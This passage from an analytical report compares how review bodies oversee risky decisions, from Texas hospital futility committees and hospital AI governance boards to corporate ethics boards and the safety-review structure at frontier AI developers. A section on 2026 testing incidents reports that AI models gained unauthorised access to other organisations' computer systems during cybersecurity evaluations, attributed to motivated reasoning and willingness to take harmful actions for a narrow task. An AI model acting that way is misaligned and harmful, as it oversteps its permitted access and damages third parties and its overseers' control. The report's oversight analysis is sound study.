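In the first survey, another 71 families agreed to stop treatment and 8 patients improved. A further 78 patients were still alive when the waiting period ended. The hospitals stopped treatment for 33 of them and continued it for 45, even though the committees had sided with the doctors and the hospitals had a legal right to stop. The published outcomes add up to 265, so some cases probably appear twice.

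Hospitals also rarely started the procedure. The 16 large hospitals used it in about 7 percent of their 974 disputes over treatment that doctors considered futile. Pope warns that such figures understate the law's influence, because a family that knows the hospital can win may give in early. He calls this the "shadow effect".

The 2023 amendments made reporting compulsory, but this has not yet helped much. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) states that the agency received no reports between September and December 2023. However, hospitals have 180 days to report, and the law took effect with only 122 days left in the year, so even a hospital that used the procedure on the first day would not have owed a report by the end of December.

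Later state reports also show almost no use, according to *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), a post on a medical futility blog. It offers four possible explanations: hospitals may be settling disputes through better communication, families may be giving in because they expect to lose, doctors may be giving in because the procedure is cumbersome and brings bad publicity, or hospitals may be failing to report. Only the first would clearly be good news, and the count alone can't show which explanations are right.

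### Who sits in judgement

The main objection to the Texas procedure is that the hospital judges its own case. Of the 200 hospitals in the early survey, 56 percent had a separate committee for these reviews. Half of those committees had five or fewer members, most had only doctors and administrators, and hardly any included a member of the public. Robert Truog, a Harvard professor whom Pope quotes, calls the arrangement "hardly an impartial tribunal".

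Money makes the objection stronger, since long stays in intensive care are expensive and some patients cannot pay. One major Houston hospital stopped treatment for at least seven patients who had no public or private insurance. In another Houston case, a patient who had used up her Medicaid benefits suffered brain damage after her breathing tube fell out in hospital. The hospital began the procedure within days, and court papers filed on her behalf alleged a conflict of interest. Neither example proves that a committee decided wrongly, but a family could reasonably doubt that hospital employees would ignore such facts.

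Defenders reply that the alternatives are worse. Litigation is slow and public, and the patient often dies before the court rules. The law's main drafters call it the worst method for these disputes "except for all the others", and agree that it could be improved. The search for a transfer is also an outside check, though a weak one. If no other hospital will treat the patient, the committee's view is probably not eccentric, but few hospitals want a patient whom another hospital's committee has already ruled against, and families used to have only ten days to find a transfer.

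Some former critics have accepted the law. In a joint court brief, Texas Alliance for Life and its allies report that the Texans for Life Coalition, which once opposed the act, now considers it imperfect but reasonable. The Texas Hospital Association's *End-of-Life Care in Texas Hospitals* describes eight months of negotiation over the 2023 bill, and nobody testified against the bill at the House committee hearing. Political agreement is valuable in such a bitter dispute, but it does not make the committees independent. The bill gave families more time and better notice and kept the treating clinicians out of the private discussion, but it did not require any committee member from outside the hospital.

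Pope mentions proposals to draw at least a quarter of the members from outside the staff, or to use a wholly external committee. An AI committee could easily copy the first. Its members usually work for the organisation that hopes to save money with the system under review, whereas an outside member's career does not depend on that employer. But a part-time outsider will have even less time than the other members to learn how the hospital works.

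### Who decides in health systems

At Stanford, HEAL-AI investigates the ethics of an AI system and reports to the health system's Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to use it. The ethics team also coaches the project team on how to strengthen its plan, and sometimes helps the organisation say no. This arrangement saves the executives time, because they can read a finished report. It also lets the ethics team be frank with a project team without having to rule on its proposal afterwards. But the executives can approve a system against the team's advice. Requiring them to give written reasons when they do, as the AMA recommends for doctors, would at least leave a record.

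Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* gives its AI committee the power to "endorse or defer" a system. The IT department looks for an endorsement before it commits staff, so the committee can effectively hold up anything that needs IT support. The committee may also have a model run in the background for six months before deciding whether clinicians should use it. Unlike waiting for a slot on the agenda, this delay produces evidence.

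Endorsement at Michigan requires a unanimous vote, with at least six of the nine voting departments present. Suppose each department sends one voter, and each voter independently objects to 5 percent of proposals. With all nine present, the chance of approval is 0.95⁹, or 63 percent. With six present, it is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. Real members influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative, but under a unanimity rule poor attendance makes approval easier. The rule also lets the one member who understands a technical flaw stop the system, provided that member attends.

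CommonSpirit, a system of 150 hospitals, lets its 25-member committee reject proposals. By July 2026 the committee had rejected 17 proposed uses, while the system's dashboard tracked 260 active AI tools, according to the American Hospital Association. CommonSpirit turned away an ambient scribe vendor that could not meet its requirements on patient data. It was renegotiating the vendor's contract, so this was probably closer to withdrawing an existing tool than to refusing a new one. Renewal is a good time to withdraw a tool because the hospital can leave without breaking a contract.

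Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, delegates decisions to teams within each domain, such as clinical care or billing. The teams look for risks, approve systems and put them into use, with a target of 30 days from idea to decision. Their members should know the work well and have the authority to act. But a team that wants a tool, approves it and then runs it is even less independent than a Texas hospital committee, which at least excludes the doctor whose decision it is reviewing. Intermountain has written responsibility for AI into the charter of every board committee, which may provide some check on the teams.

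### Why a count of refusals proves little

CommonSpirit's 17 rejections and 260 tools in use aren't enough to calculate the share of proposals its committee rejects. Some of the tools may predate the committee, and the count of 260 leaves out proposals that are still waiting or that their sponsors dropped, as well as tools that the committee approved and the hospital later retired.

Even a correct rejection rate would not measure how well the committee identified flawed proposals. Suppose it had considered exactly 277 proposals and rejected 17. If 20 proposals were seriously flawed and all 17 rejections were among them, the committee caught 85 percent of the flawed proposals. If 100 were seriously flawed, including all 17 it rejected, it caught 17 percent. If the 17 were all sound, it caught no flawed proposals and kept 17 useful tools out of the hospitals.

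A low number of rejections can also be a sign of success. Once project teams know that the committee rejects vendors with weak data protection, they may stop proposing them, much as Texas families settle disputes that they expect to lose. Or teams may learn to describe their proposals more cleverly. To find out which has happened, an organisation would need to record every proposal, including those that sponsors drop, along with the changes the committee required and the problems that appeared after approval. CommonSpirit's 17 rejections do establish that the committee can reject proposals and that the organisation has let those decisions stand.

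### Power without hours

The case against giving a volunteer committee binding power is that it turns a shortage of hours into a choice between careless approval and delay. Michigan's committee meets for 90 minutes a month, or 18 hours a year. A committee on that schedule can give 36 proposals half an hour each. If 108 arrive, it can give them ten minutes each, or keep to half an hour and leave 72 undecided at the end of the year. (Michigan's co-chairs examine requests before the meeting, and members do some work outside it, but that time is limited too.)

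Research committees with the power to refuse have had both outcomes, with hurried reviews at the American boards that Yessian studied and long waits in Tanzania. An advisory committee with the same workload would also miss problems, but it would not delay good systems. Careless approval may even be worse than no review, since managers are likely to check a system less themselves once a committee has approved it.

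The opposing argument is that committees lack hours because they lack power. Executives have more reason to pay for reviewers if they cannot launch a product without a review. Project teams also have a reason to consult a committee early, while changes are easy to make, if the committee could later stop the project. The American Hospital Association partly agrees. It recommends oversight with real authority, but also wants the committee to meet often enough to keep up with AI.

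A little evidence suggests that committees with formal power receive more cases. According to Pope, Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas had 14 futility disputes in the 12 months before the Texas law took effect and 36 in the 16 months after, a rise from about 1.2 a month to 2.25. Doctors may have become readier to raise a dispute once there was a way to end it. But this is only one hospital, and its doctors may instead have begun to call more cases futile. Annas and Grodin suspect the opposite effect, that doctors avoid committees whose advice they would find hard to reject. The two effects are compatible, since the Texas law offers doctors something they want. An AI committee offers project teams mostly work and risk, so it should expect them to avoid it unless the IT or purchasing department makes review compulsory.

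The evidence that giving a committee power gets it more staff is weaker. American IRBs had held binding authority for about 25 years when Yessian found them overloaded. An executive facing a backlog of reviews has cheaper options than hiring, such as pressing the committee to work faster or exempting a favourite project. Power probably makes it easier for a committee to ask for staff, but an organisation that grants power now and promises staff later may never provide them.

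A committee with binding power also needs a rule for what happens when it runs out of time. If proposals go ahead automatically after 30 days without a decision, a backlog lets unreviewed systems into use. Requiring approval prevents this, but a backlog then blocks useful systems. Automatic approval may be tolerable for a system that drafts meeting notes, but requiring approval is clearly safer for one that recommends drug doses.

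For a committee with very few hours, the best power to ask for first is probably that of returning an incomplete proposal and holding it until the project team supplies what is missing. The committee can ask for a missing local test in minutes. The testing may take weeks, but the people who want the system do that work.

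## Internal review bodies at AI developers and other companies

Companies that develop AI, or use it in banking or online services, review their own systems. The largest developers employ teams to test models. But some companies' review boards depend on volunteers, and the executives who make the final decision usually have many other duties.

### Algorithm review boards

Hadley and colleagues, who call AI review bodies "algorithm review boards", contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 between July and September 2023, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Eight worked in industry, and three each in universities, government and non-profits. The researchers wanted people who did technical work, because executives and marketing staff might know a company's policy without having seen it in practice. They recruited partly at conferences and through other participants, so they probably reached people whose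 employers take review more seriously than most.

Eight of the 17 had a review board at work:

| Sector | How members join | How often it meets | Can it stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Volunteer | Quarterly | No |
| Technology | Volunteer | As releases require | No |
| Health | Volunteer | As releases require | Yes, by majority vote |
| Health | Volunteer | Monthly | Yes, by unanimous vote |
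| Health | Volunteer | Members comment separately | No |
| Health | Part of the job | Monthly, and as releases require | Yes, the co-chairs decide |
| Finance | Part of the job | Members comment separately | Yes, by consensus |
| Finance | Part of the job | Members comment separately | Yes, by consensus |

All three boards whose members serve as part of their jobs can stop a system, compared with two of the five volunteer boards. This may be a coincidence, since three boards picked at random from the eight would all have that power about 18 percent of the time. Two of the three are also in finance, where companies were already used to checking their statistical models. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a company that lets a committee block its products has a reason to make sure the members attend.

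Two interviewees said more colleagues had volunteered for the board than it needed, but another said it was hard to get volunteers' contributions on time because their main jobs came first. Some boards with 12 or more members assigned each review to three or four people. One organisation had required every developer to present to the board, but switched to written reviews when coordinating calendars became too hard.

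Approval times varied widely. At one finance company, a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly, while a complex one took two weeks to a month. At one health organisation, approval for a system connected to patients' records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. The study does not report how many hours members worked, so it is unclear how much of that time they spent reviewing and how much the project spent waiting.

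When the researchers asked what makes internal review succeed, ten of the 17 named integration with the organisation's existing bodies or methods. Banks, for example, already have model risk officers, who check the models used for lending and similar decisions. Having these officers review AI systems too gives the reviewers paid hours, a place in the release process and colleagues who are used to waiting for reviews, all of which a new committee would have to obtain.

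Six interviewees named support from leaders, and three thought it mattered most. They said that committed leaders often provided staff and money as well as attention. To secure this support, Candelon and colleagues propose that a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, chair the board and sign off every AI project. This would bring the board's concerns directly to senior management, but every project would have to wait for one busy person's approval.

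The most common difficulty, named by 13 interviewees, was the tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said people saw review as losing the company money because it slowed development. Three feared that review would be vulnerable in an economic downturn.

These findings are informed opinions. Nobody compared the harms caused by AI at companies with and without integrated boards, and nine of the interviewees had no board. The finding about integration is more persuasive than most because the finance interviewees described an arrangement that already worked in their companies. The finding may not help a young technology company that has no risk department to integrate with.

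### From full-time to an hour a week

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out three levels of time commitment that a company could ask of its board members. The table converts each level into hours per year and shows how long one member would take to do 36 hours of work, the earlier rough estimate for the interviews in one of Stanford's ethics reviews.

| Commitment | Hours a week | Hours in a 50-week year | Time to do 36 hours of work |
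|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | About 40 | 2,000 | Under a week |
| Part-time | 15–20 | 750–1,000 | About two weeks |
| Light | 1–2, or as needed | 50–100 | 18 to 36 weeks |

Most people in hospital ethics programmes give less than an hour a week, which is below even the lightest of these levels.

Schuett and colleagues argue that board members with more time can examine individual cases more closely, which matters most when cases are complex and the stakes are high. Full-time members would also learn how the company really works. A board needs that knowledge to judge the company's risk management, and Schuett and colleagues doubt that a part-time board could do this properly. A board that only interprets the company's ethical principles, or advises directors on strategy, could probably manage with less time.

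Full-time membership costs more and makes members harder to recruit, because few people have the right expertise and most of them already have jobs they would not leave. None of the outside boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at seemed to require full-time work.

Schuett and colleagues think unpaid membership is reasonable only for boards that require little time, but they also warn that a company can use its funding to influence the board. A full-time member whose whole salary comes from the company risks much more by criticizing it than a member who gives an hour a week and earns a living elsewhere. Longer hours therefore tend to make reviewers better informed but less independent, unless a body outside the company's control pays them.

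Choosing between an internal and an outside board involves a similar trade-off. Employees on an internal board can more easily get information and understand the company's habits, but managers can disband the board whenever they like. A contract can oblige the company to follow an outside board's decisions, though a court would normally award compensation for a breach instead of forcing the company to comply. An outside board also depends heavily on what the company chooses to show it. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can hide important information in long documents, which works best against readers with little time.

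Their paper relies on a handful of public examples and does not measure how well any board reduced risk. Three outside boards allow a limited check on its argument.

### Google, Axon and Meta

| | Google's advisory council | Axon's ethics board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Full meetings | Four a year planned | Two a year | One a year, plus special meetings |
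| Pay | None | $5,000 a year and $5,000 per meeting attended | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| Power | Advice | Advice | Binding decisions on content |

The immediate trouble with Google's short-lived 2019 council was its membership, although the episode is often cited as a warning about boards with too little time. Many employees objected to two members, the president of a right-wing think tank and the head of a drone company, and employees petitioned for their removal. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Full-time, well-paid members would have faced the same petitions. The episode supports Schuett and colleagues' advice to have a committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. The planned four meetings a year were certainly few, but the episode does not show whether they would have been enough.

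Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, gave its AI ethics board better support. Members could contact the company between meetings, and an outside organisation, the Policing Project, did research and drafted reports for them. Members who attended both of the year's meetings earned $15,000 plus travel costs. The board lasted about three years and published two annual reports, so part-time members with paid help can produce published work.

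In June 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones for use in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the 11 members resigned. The company paused the project at about the same time, amid wide public criticism, so the effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the criticism. Longer hours would not have helped the members, because the company did not consult them before the announcement. An advisory board needs a rule that certain decisions must come to it, and someone senior enough to enforce that rule.

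Resignation is an adviser's strongest protest, but members can use it only once. Axon effectively lost its board, and later that year announced a new council, with 11 members in the United States and 7 in Britain, to give feedback on a limited number of products. One advantage of volunteers and lightly paid members is that they can resign more easily than staff.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have other jobs, but the board can make binding decisions that overturn the company's choices about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board whose decisions were binding. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice. Meta pays several years of funding in advance into a trust, which funds the company that runs the board, so Meta's managers cannot easily cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling.

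This arrangement is expensive. The board's annual budget was $20 million, or about $900,000 per member including staff and other costs. Axon's fees for 11 members who attended both meetings would have totaled $165,000.

Meta's board also has an easier task than reviewing AI systems before release. Its members rule on particular posts, usually after people have seen them, and the platforms keep running while they deliberate. One of its committees sets the criteria for choosing cases, and the board can take as many as it has time for. A body that must approve every new model cannot choose its caseload. Every week it takes to decide also delays a product, so managers would resist giving it the same power.

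### Testers and deciders at Anthropic

At the companies that build the most capable models, one group usually tests a model and another decides whether to release it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this division in unusual detail.

Anthropic's testers work in full-time teams. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team of that name stress-tests models to find out what they can do, including in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes another team that tests whether models stay honest and harmless. The alignment team also develops methods for training Claude, so it partly examines its own work. Knowing how a model was made may help the team find faults, but its dual role makes a second opinion more valuable.

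Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, sets out what happens to the testers' findings. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report on its models. The main roles are as follows:

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
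| Staff experts | Test results and other evidence | Assess the risks and write the report |
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The report and colleagues' criticisms | Decide whether to develop or release models |
| Board of directors | The same papers, after the decision | Approve or reject the report in one special case |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same papers, and regular briefings | The same, and request an outside review |
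| Outside reviewers | The report with few or no redactions | Publish their criticisms |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the policy, approves decisions on models and checks whether the work has enough resources. The officer can also hold another job. Jared Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer when appointed to the post in October 2024.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect some of its directors. Its trustees are part-time. The first five, named in 2023, included the heads of the research organisation RAND and the charity Evidence Action.

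The special case arises when the company admits that the industry-wide risk from AI is high but argues that its own models add relatively little to it. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the directors and the trustees must both approve the report. The rule brings in outsiders when a company is most tempted to excuse itself by pointing to its competitors. However, the executives largely control the argument they present, so they can influence whether the rule applies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, notes that the reports let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptable, even if it proceeds.

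Outside reviewers normally see the report only after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have the outside review finished before the directors and trustees see the report, which would make the criticism more useful to them. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research and the published version leaves out important information.

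In April 2026, the trustees gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. These powers suit trustees with little time, because they can get a thorough investigation without doing it themselves.

Anthropic does not say how many hours any of these people spend on review, but the length of the reports gives some idea of the work involved. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the August 2026 report is 186 pages long, which would take just over six hours to read at two minutes a page. A trustee who gave one or two hours a week could finish it in three to six weeks, comfortably within the interval between reports. Checking whether the experts'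 tests support their conclusions would take far longer, and no part-time trustee could do it alone. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and some of them will know enough to spot an error and will have a confidential channel for reporting a breach of the policy.

Full-time staff also run short of time. Anthropic logged that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged the effect on safety minimal. It extended the interval between rounds to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. The longer interval probably improved each round of tests, but it also gives a model more time to change before anyone tests it again.

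Staff often use a model before customers do, so review before public release can miss the period of internal use. SC Media reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's employees were already heavily using an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section of about a page on the review before such internal use. Under the policy, the company must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The public may therefore learn of the risk after staff have begun using the model.

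### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The other three large developers also separate testing from deciding, although their public descriptions are older and they may have changed their arrangements since.

Under the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, staff test the models, and a Safety Advisory Group of senior safety employees reviews the results and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Zico Kolter chaired that committee in 2025 while also working as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

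Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or releasing a model and on what conditions. A separate council considers extreme risks from future systems. Both appear to be committees of employees who also have other work, not permanent teams. An earlier committee at the company played a key part in decisions about releasing AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

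Microsoft's AETHER Committee, which had 20 members when Schuett and colleagues counted them, advises the company's leaders on AI. It gets technical help by inviting engineers to join its working groups, without making them all committee members. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, executive officers or people they appoint make the final decision on the company's most capable models.

None of these descriptions gives the hours that committee members work or how often leaders overrule them. The companies could easily collect both figures. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell a group that spends a week on each model from one that approves a summary in a meeting.

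Drawing on experience at the bank J.P. Morgan and Columbia University, Chen, Storchan and Kurshan (2021) wrote in *Beyond Fairness Metrics* that a small group, mostly business executives, makes the design decisions about AI in most companies, and that other staff often see only the details they need for their own work. A review committee in such a company may have enough time and still not know what information to request.

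A large AI developer can pay people to study the evidence full-time, whereas in most hospitals nobody has time to study it before the review committee meets. But the developer's reviewers send their report to a few executives who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Hiring more testers would give those executives better evidence without making them more independent.

### The testing incidents of 2026

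In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI announced its case on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old records, and the earliest incident it found dated from April. About three months therefore passed before anyone at Anthropic recognised that incident. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six of them, or about one run in 23,500.

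Spot checks would probably have missed the six, since a reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of them. Reading all the runs at ten minutes each would have taken one person nearly 12 years of full-time work. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. That brought the total to four incidents, all in test environments built by the same outside partner. Nobody could have read that many transcripts, so software must have done most of the searching.

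Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security, to the models' motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion they already favoured), and to their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The post also covers a separate incident during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

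The company had already described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and behaviour. Its testers had noticed the tendencies, but this was not enough to prevent the incidents. The explanation gives no grounds for blaming a shortage of reviewers. A body that only reads test results before a release would have been too late to prevent the harm, which occurred during the tests. To prevent such incidents, someone has to review the test set-up, including parts that an outside partner runs, before the test begins.

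Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its controls on testing, according to *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Valverde, 2026). The company also planned an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In its August risk report, it cited the incidents when it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for a category that includes models tampering with an organisation's systems.

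The same report corrected an earlier one. It disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict the company had reached in February. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers the lapse, which was unrelated to the cybersecurity tests. The lapse shows that a company with full-time safety staff can publish a risk assessment and find a serious gap in its safeguards months later. Repeating the assessment can reveal such a gap, but a committee that approves a system once and never reviews it again would not find it.

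In October, METR published an outside opinion on part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start. Under Anthropic's policy for a full outside review, reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like. METR expected different terms for its future work.

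On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger step, which news reports describe differently. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training the next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, to give the company time to improve security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

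Amodei may have announced both a delay in training and a pause in general release, but they have different effects. Delaying training postpones the model and any risk from testing it or using it inside the company. Pausing general release keeps a finished model from the public, but employees could still use it, as they were using Model 2 in August.

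## How to tell whether a review body catches real risks

A review body can easily count its meetings, reviews and refusals, but these numbers measure only activity. They don't measure detection, which is the share of serious risks that reviewers notice in the systems they examine, or effect, which is the harm that the review prevents. A busy committee may detect very little, and even good detection has no effect if managers ignore the warnings.

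National Academies Press' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises a study by Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum of research that American IRBs at 61 institutions reviewed in 1974 and 1975. The boards asked for changes or more information in half of the projects, most often because of the consent form. But when Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum scored the forms for readability and completeness, the revised versions were on average no better than the originals. At least 96 percent of board members and researchers believed that review had protected people to some extent. They may have been right, since boards changed other things too, but neither their opinion nor the number of changes would have shown that the forms had not improved.

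Effect is the hardest of the three to measure. As *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out, measuring the harm an IRB prevents would require a comparison group of people in unreviewed research, which would be very difficult or impossible to arrange. An AI committee faces the same problem with dangerous systems, because few hospitals would agree to skip the review of a drug-dosing tool for an experiment. Most committees would do better to measure detection first.

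### How rarely hospitals check

In the national survey, Fox and colleagues found that only 19.1 percent of hospitals with an active ethics consultation service had a formal process for evaluating it using data from its consultations, down from 28.0 percent in 2000. The share fell during the two decades in which the profession wrote most of its standards.

Among major teaching hospitals, 51.0 percent had a formal process, but none of the responding hospitals with fewer than 100 beds did. At most 30 hospitals of that size answered, so the true figure could be 10 percent or a little more. This is partly excusable in small hospitals, because a service with one or two cases a year has almost nothing to evaluate.

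Many of the evaluations were also weak. Of the hospitals that described their process, 25.1 percent relied entirely on members discussing their own past cases. Members can learn from this, but they are unlikely to find a problem they all missed the first time. Only 14.1 percent mentioned a quality review by an outside ethics expert, and 7.6 percent mentioned surveying the people involved in consultations. If the hospitals that described their process were typical, fewer than 3 percent of active services had an outside expert check their work (0.141 × 0.191 = 0.027).

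An outsider can check a consultation service's work from its written records. Before the national survey began, *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) described a plan to score 300 records for quality. Scoring records costs much less than sending someone to observe consultations, but the records have to be good enough. Services in the survey kept a detailed account in their own files for 65.3 percent of consultations. Even a detailed account will leave out a problem the consultant didn't notice.

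### Trials of ethics consultation

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the main randomised trial of ethics consultation in 2003. They studied patients in adult intensive care units at seven American hospitals whose treatment involved a conflict over values, such as whether to continue aggressive life support. They randomly assigned 278 patients to be offered an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. Death rates were similar in the two groups. Among patients who died before leaving hospital, those in the consultation group had spent nearly three fewer days in hospital and about one and a half fewer days in intensive care. The researchers also interviewed doctors, nurses, patients and relatives, 87 percent of whom agreed that the consultations had helped.

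Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison of patients whose doctors did or did not ask for help. The main weakness is that stays were shorter only among patients who died, and who died was not known until after the assignment. If consultation had changed who died, the patients who died in each group would not have been comparable. The similar death rates make that less of a worry.

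A later trial, whose team also included Schneiderman, found no benefit from having an ethicist review every patient who reaches a fifth day in intensive care (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, 2013). At one San Francisco hospital, the team assigned 174 patients to this review and 210 to usual care. Among those who died, the hospital stay was 23 days with the review and 21 without it, and both groups spent 11 days in intensive care. Costs were almost identical, and neither families nor staff rated the care more highly with the ethicist.

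The two results may be compatible, because the first trial enrolled only patients with a conflict and the second enrolled everyone with a long stay. If consultation saves three days when there is a conflict, and a quarter of long-stay patients have one, the average saving would be 0.75 days, which a trial with 108 deaths could easily miss. The first result may also have been partly luck.

The Cochrane review *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* searched for studies up to September 2018 and found four randomised trials with 1,165 patients. It could not determine with certainty whether these interventions work. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, combined 15 trials, including Schneiderman's and Andereck's, but most of the others tested family meetings, decision aids or similar measures. They found no effect on mortality.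 Among patients who died, those in the intervention groups had slightly shorter stays in intensive care, by 0.15 of a standard deviation. That would be a day and a half if the standard deviation were ten days. Wang and colleagues doubt that the difference matters in practice.

These trials also left out much of what ethics consultation is for. None of the four in the Cochrane review reported on patients' quality of life, their involvement in decisions or the moral distress of those taking part. Andereck and colleagues defined "nonbeneficial treatment" as life support for patients who had spent five days in intensive care and did not survive to leave hospital. Doctors can identify such treatment only afterwards, and the definition doesn't distinguish a patient who wanted every possible chance from one who would have refused. *Clinical ethics consultations* notes that people in the field have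 criticised the measure for failing to capture patients' values. A shorter stay is clearly good for a dying patient only if the patient wanted less treatment.

Schneiderman's trial also did not measure detection, because the researchers had found the conflicts before they assigned anyone to a consultation. The results therefore do not show how many conflicts an ordinary ethics committee would have noticed.

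### The same protocol, different boards

Researchers have studied detection more directly by sending one proposal to several committees. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same protocol to 12 British committees whose members did not know about the exercise. The protocol was for a trial of whether to pause milk feeds when premature babies receive a blood transfusion. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out, and the information sheet suggested that participation might be safer than ordinary care.

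Nine committees approved the protocol and three rejected it. Of the 66 possible pairs of committees, 39 (59 percent) reached the same decision. The committees agreed more about what needed discussion. Ten questioned the claim about safety, nine questioned the opt-out consent, and none objected to the use of electronic patient records. All three rejections were over consent, so the other six committees that questioned the opt-out consent accepted it after hearing the researchers' reasons.

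Such a disagreement doesn't show that anyone missed a risk, because reasonable people differ over opt-out consent. A measure of detection should count the committees that raised the issue, regardless of how they voted. Even that count may overstate detection here, since 61 of the 88 invited committees declined, and those that agreed may have been more confident in their work.

In 1982 Goldman and Katz reported sending three protocols to 32 American university IRBs, of which 22 took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form. The boards mostly objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify what was wrong with them. A board can therefore send back a bad proposal for the wrong reason, and the researchers may then fix the wrong thing. Accounts of the study differ on how readily the boards approved the flawed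 designs.

The chair of one participating board replied that judging scientific design was not an IRB's job. Whether or not the chair was right, the reply shows that an evaluator and a committee need to agree beforehand on which faults the committee should catch. An AI committee, for example, might need to decide whether to count a weak business case as a risk or to count only dangers to patients.

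### How many hospitals test their AI

In its annual IT survey, the American Hospital Association asks hospitals how many of their predictive models they have tested on data from their own hospital or health system. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62.6 percent of hospitals using such models in 2023 had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 45 percent had tested most or all of them for bias. In 2024 the figures were 70.7 and 56.9 percent, a large improvement for one year, but more than two in five hospitals still had not tested most of their models for bias. In 2024, 58.1 percent checked their models after putting them into use.

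In a 2025 *Health Affairs* article based on the 2023 survey, Nong and colleagues found that local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or developed their own models. Hussein, Zink and colleagues suggest one reason in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026). They reviewed published guidance on AI governance and found that most of it suited large academic health systems with specialists in data science, statistics and IT. A small hospital that buys a model from its records vendor may have nobody able to run the recommended tests.

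Some hospitals may not know whom to ask for the developer's test results. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024.

The testing figures measure whether hospitals reported testing their models. The survey is voluntary, and the chief information officer usually fills it in. A hospital that ran one quick comparison counts the same as one that spent months testing, and the percentages do not show how often a test led anyone to change or drop a model.

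The testing questions also cover only predictive AI, so a hospital could have tested all its predictive models and none of its generative tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. Nearly three-quarters of hospitals now use AI to draft notes from appointments.

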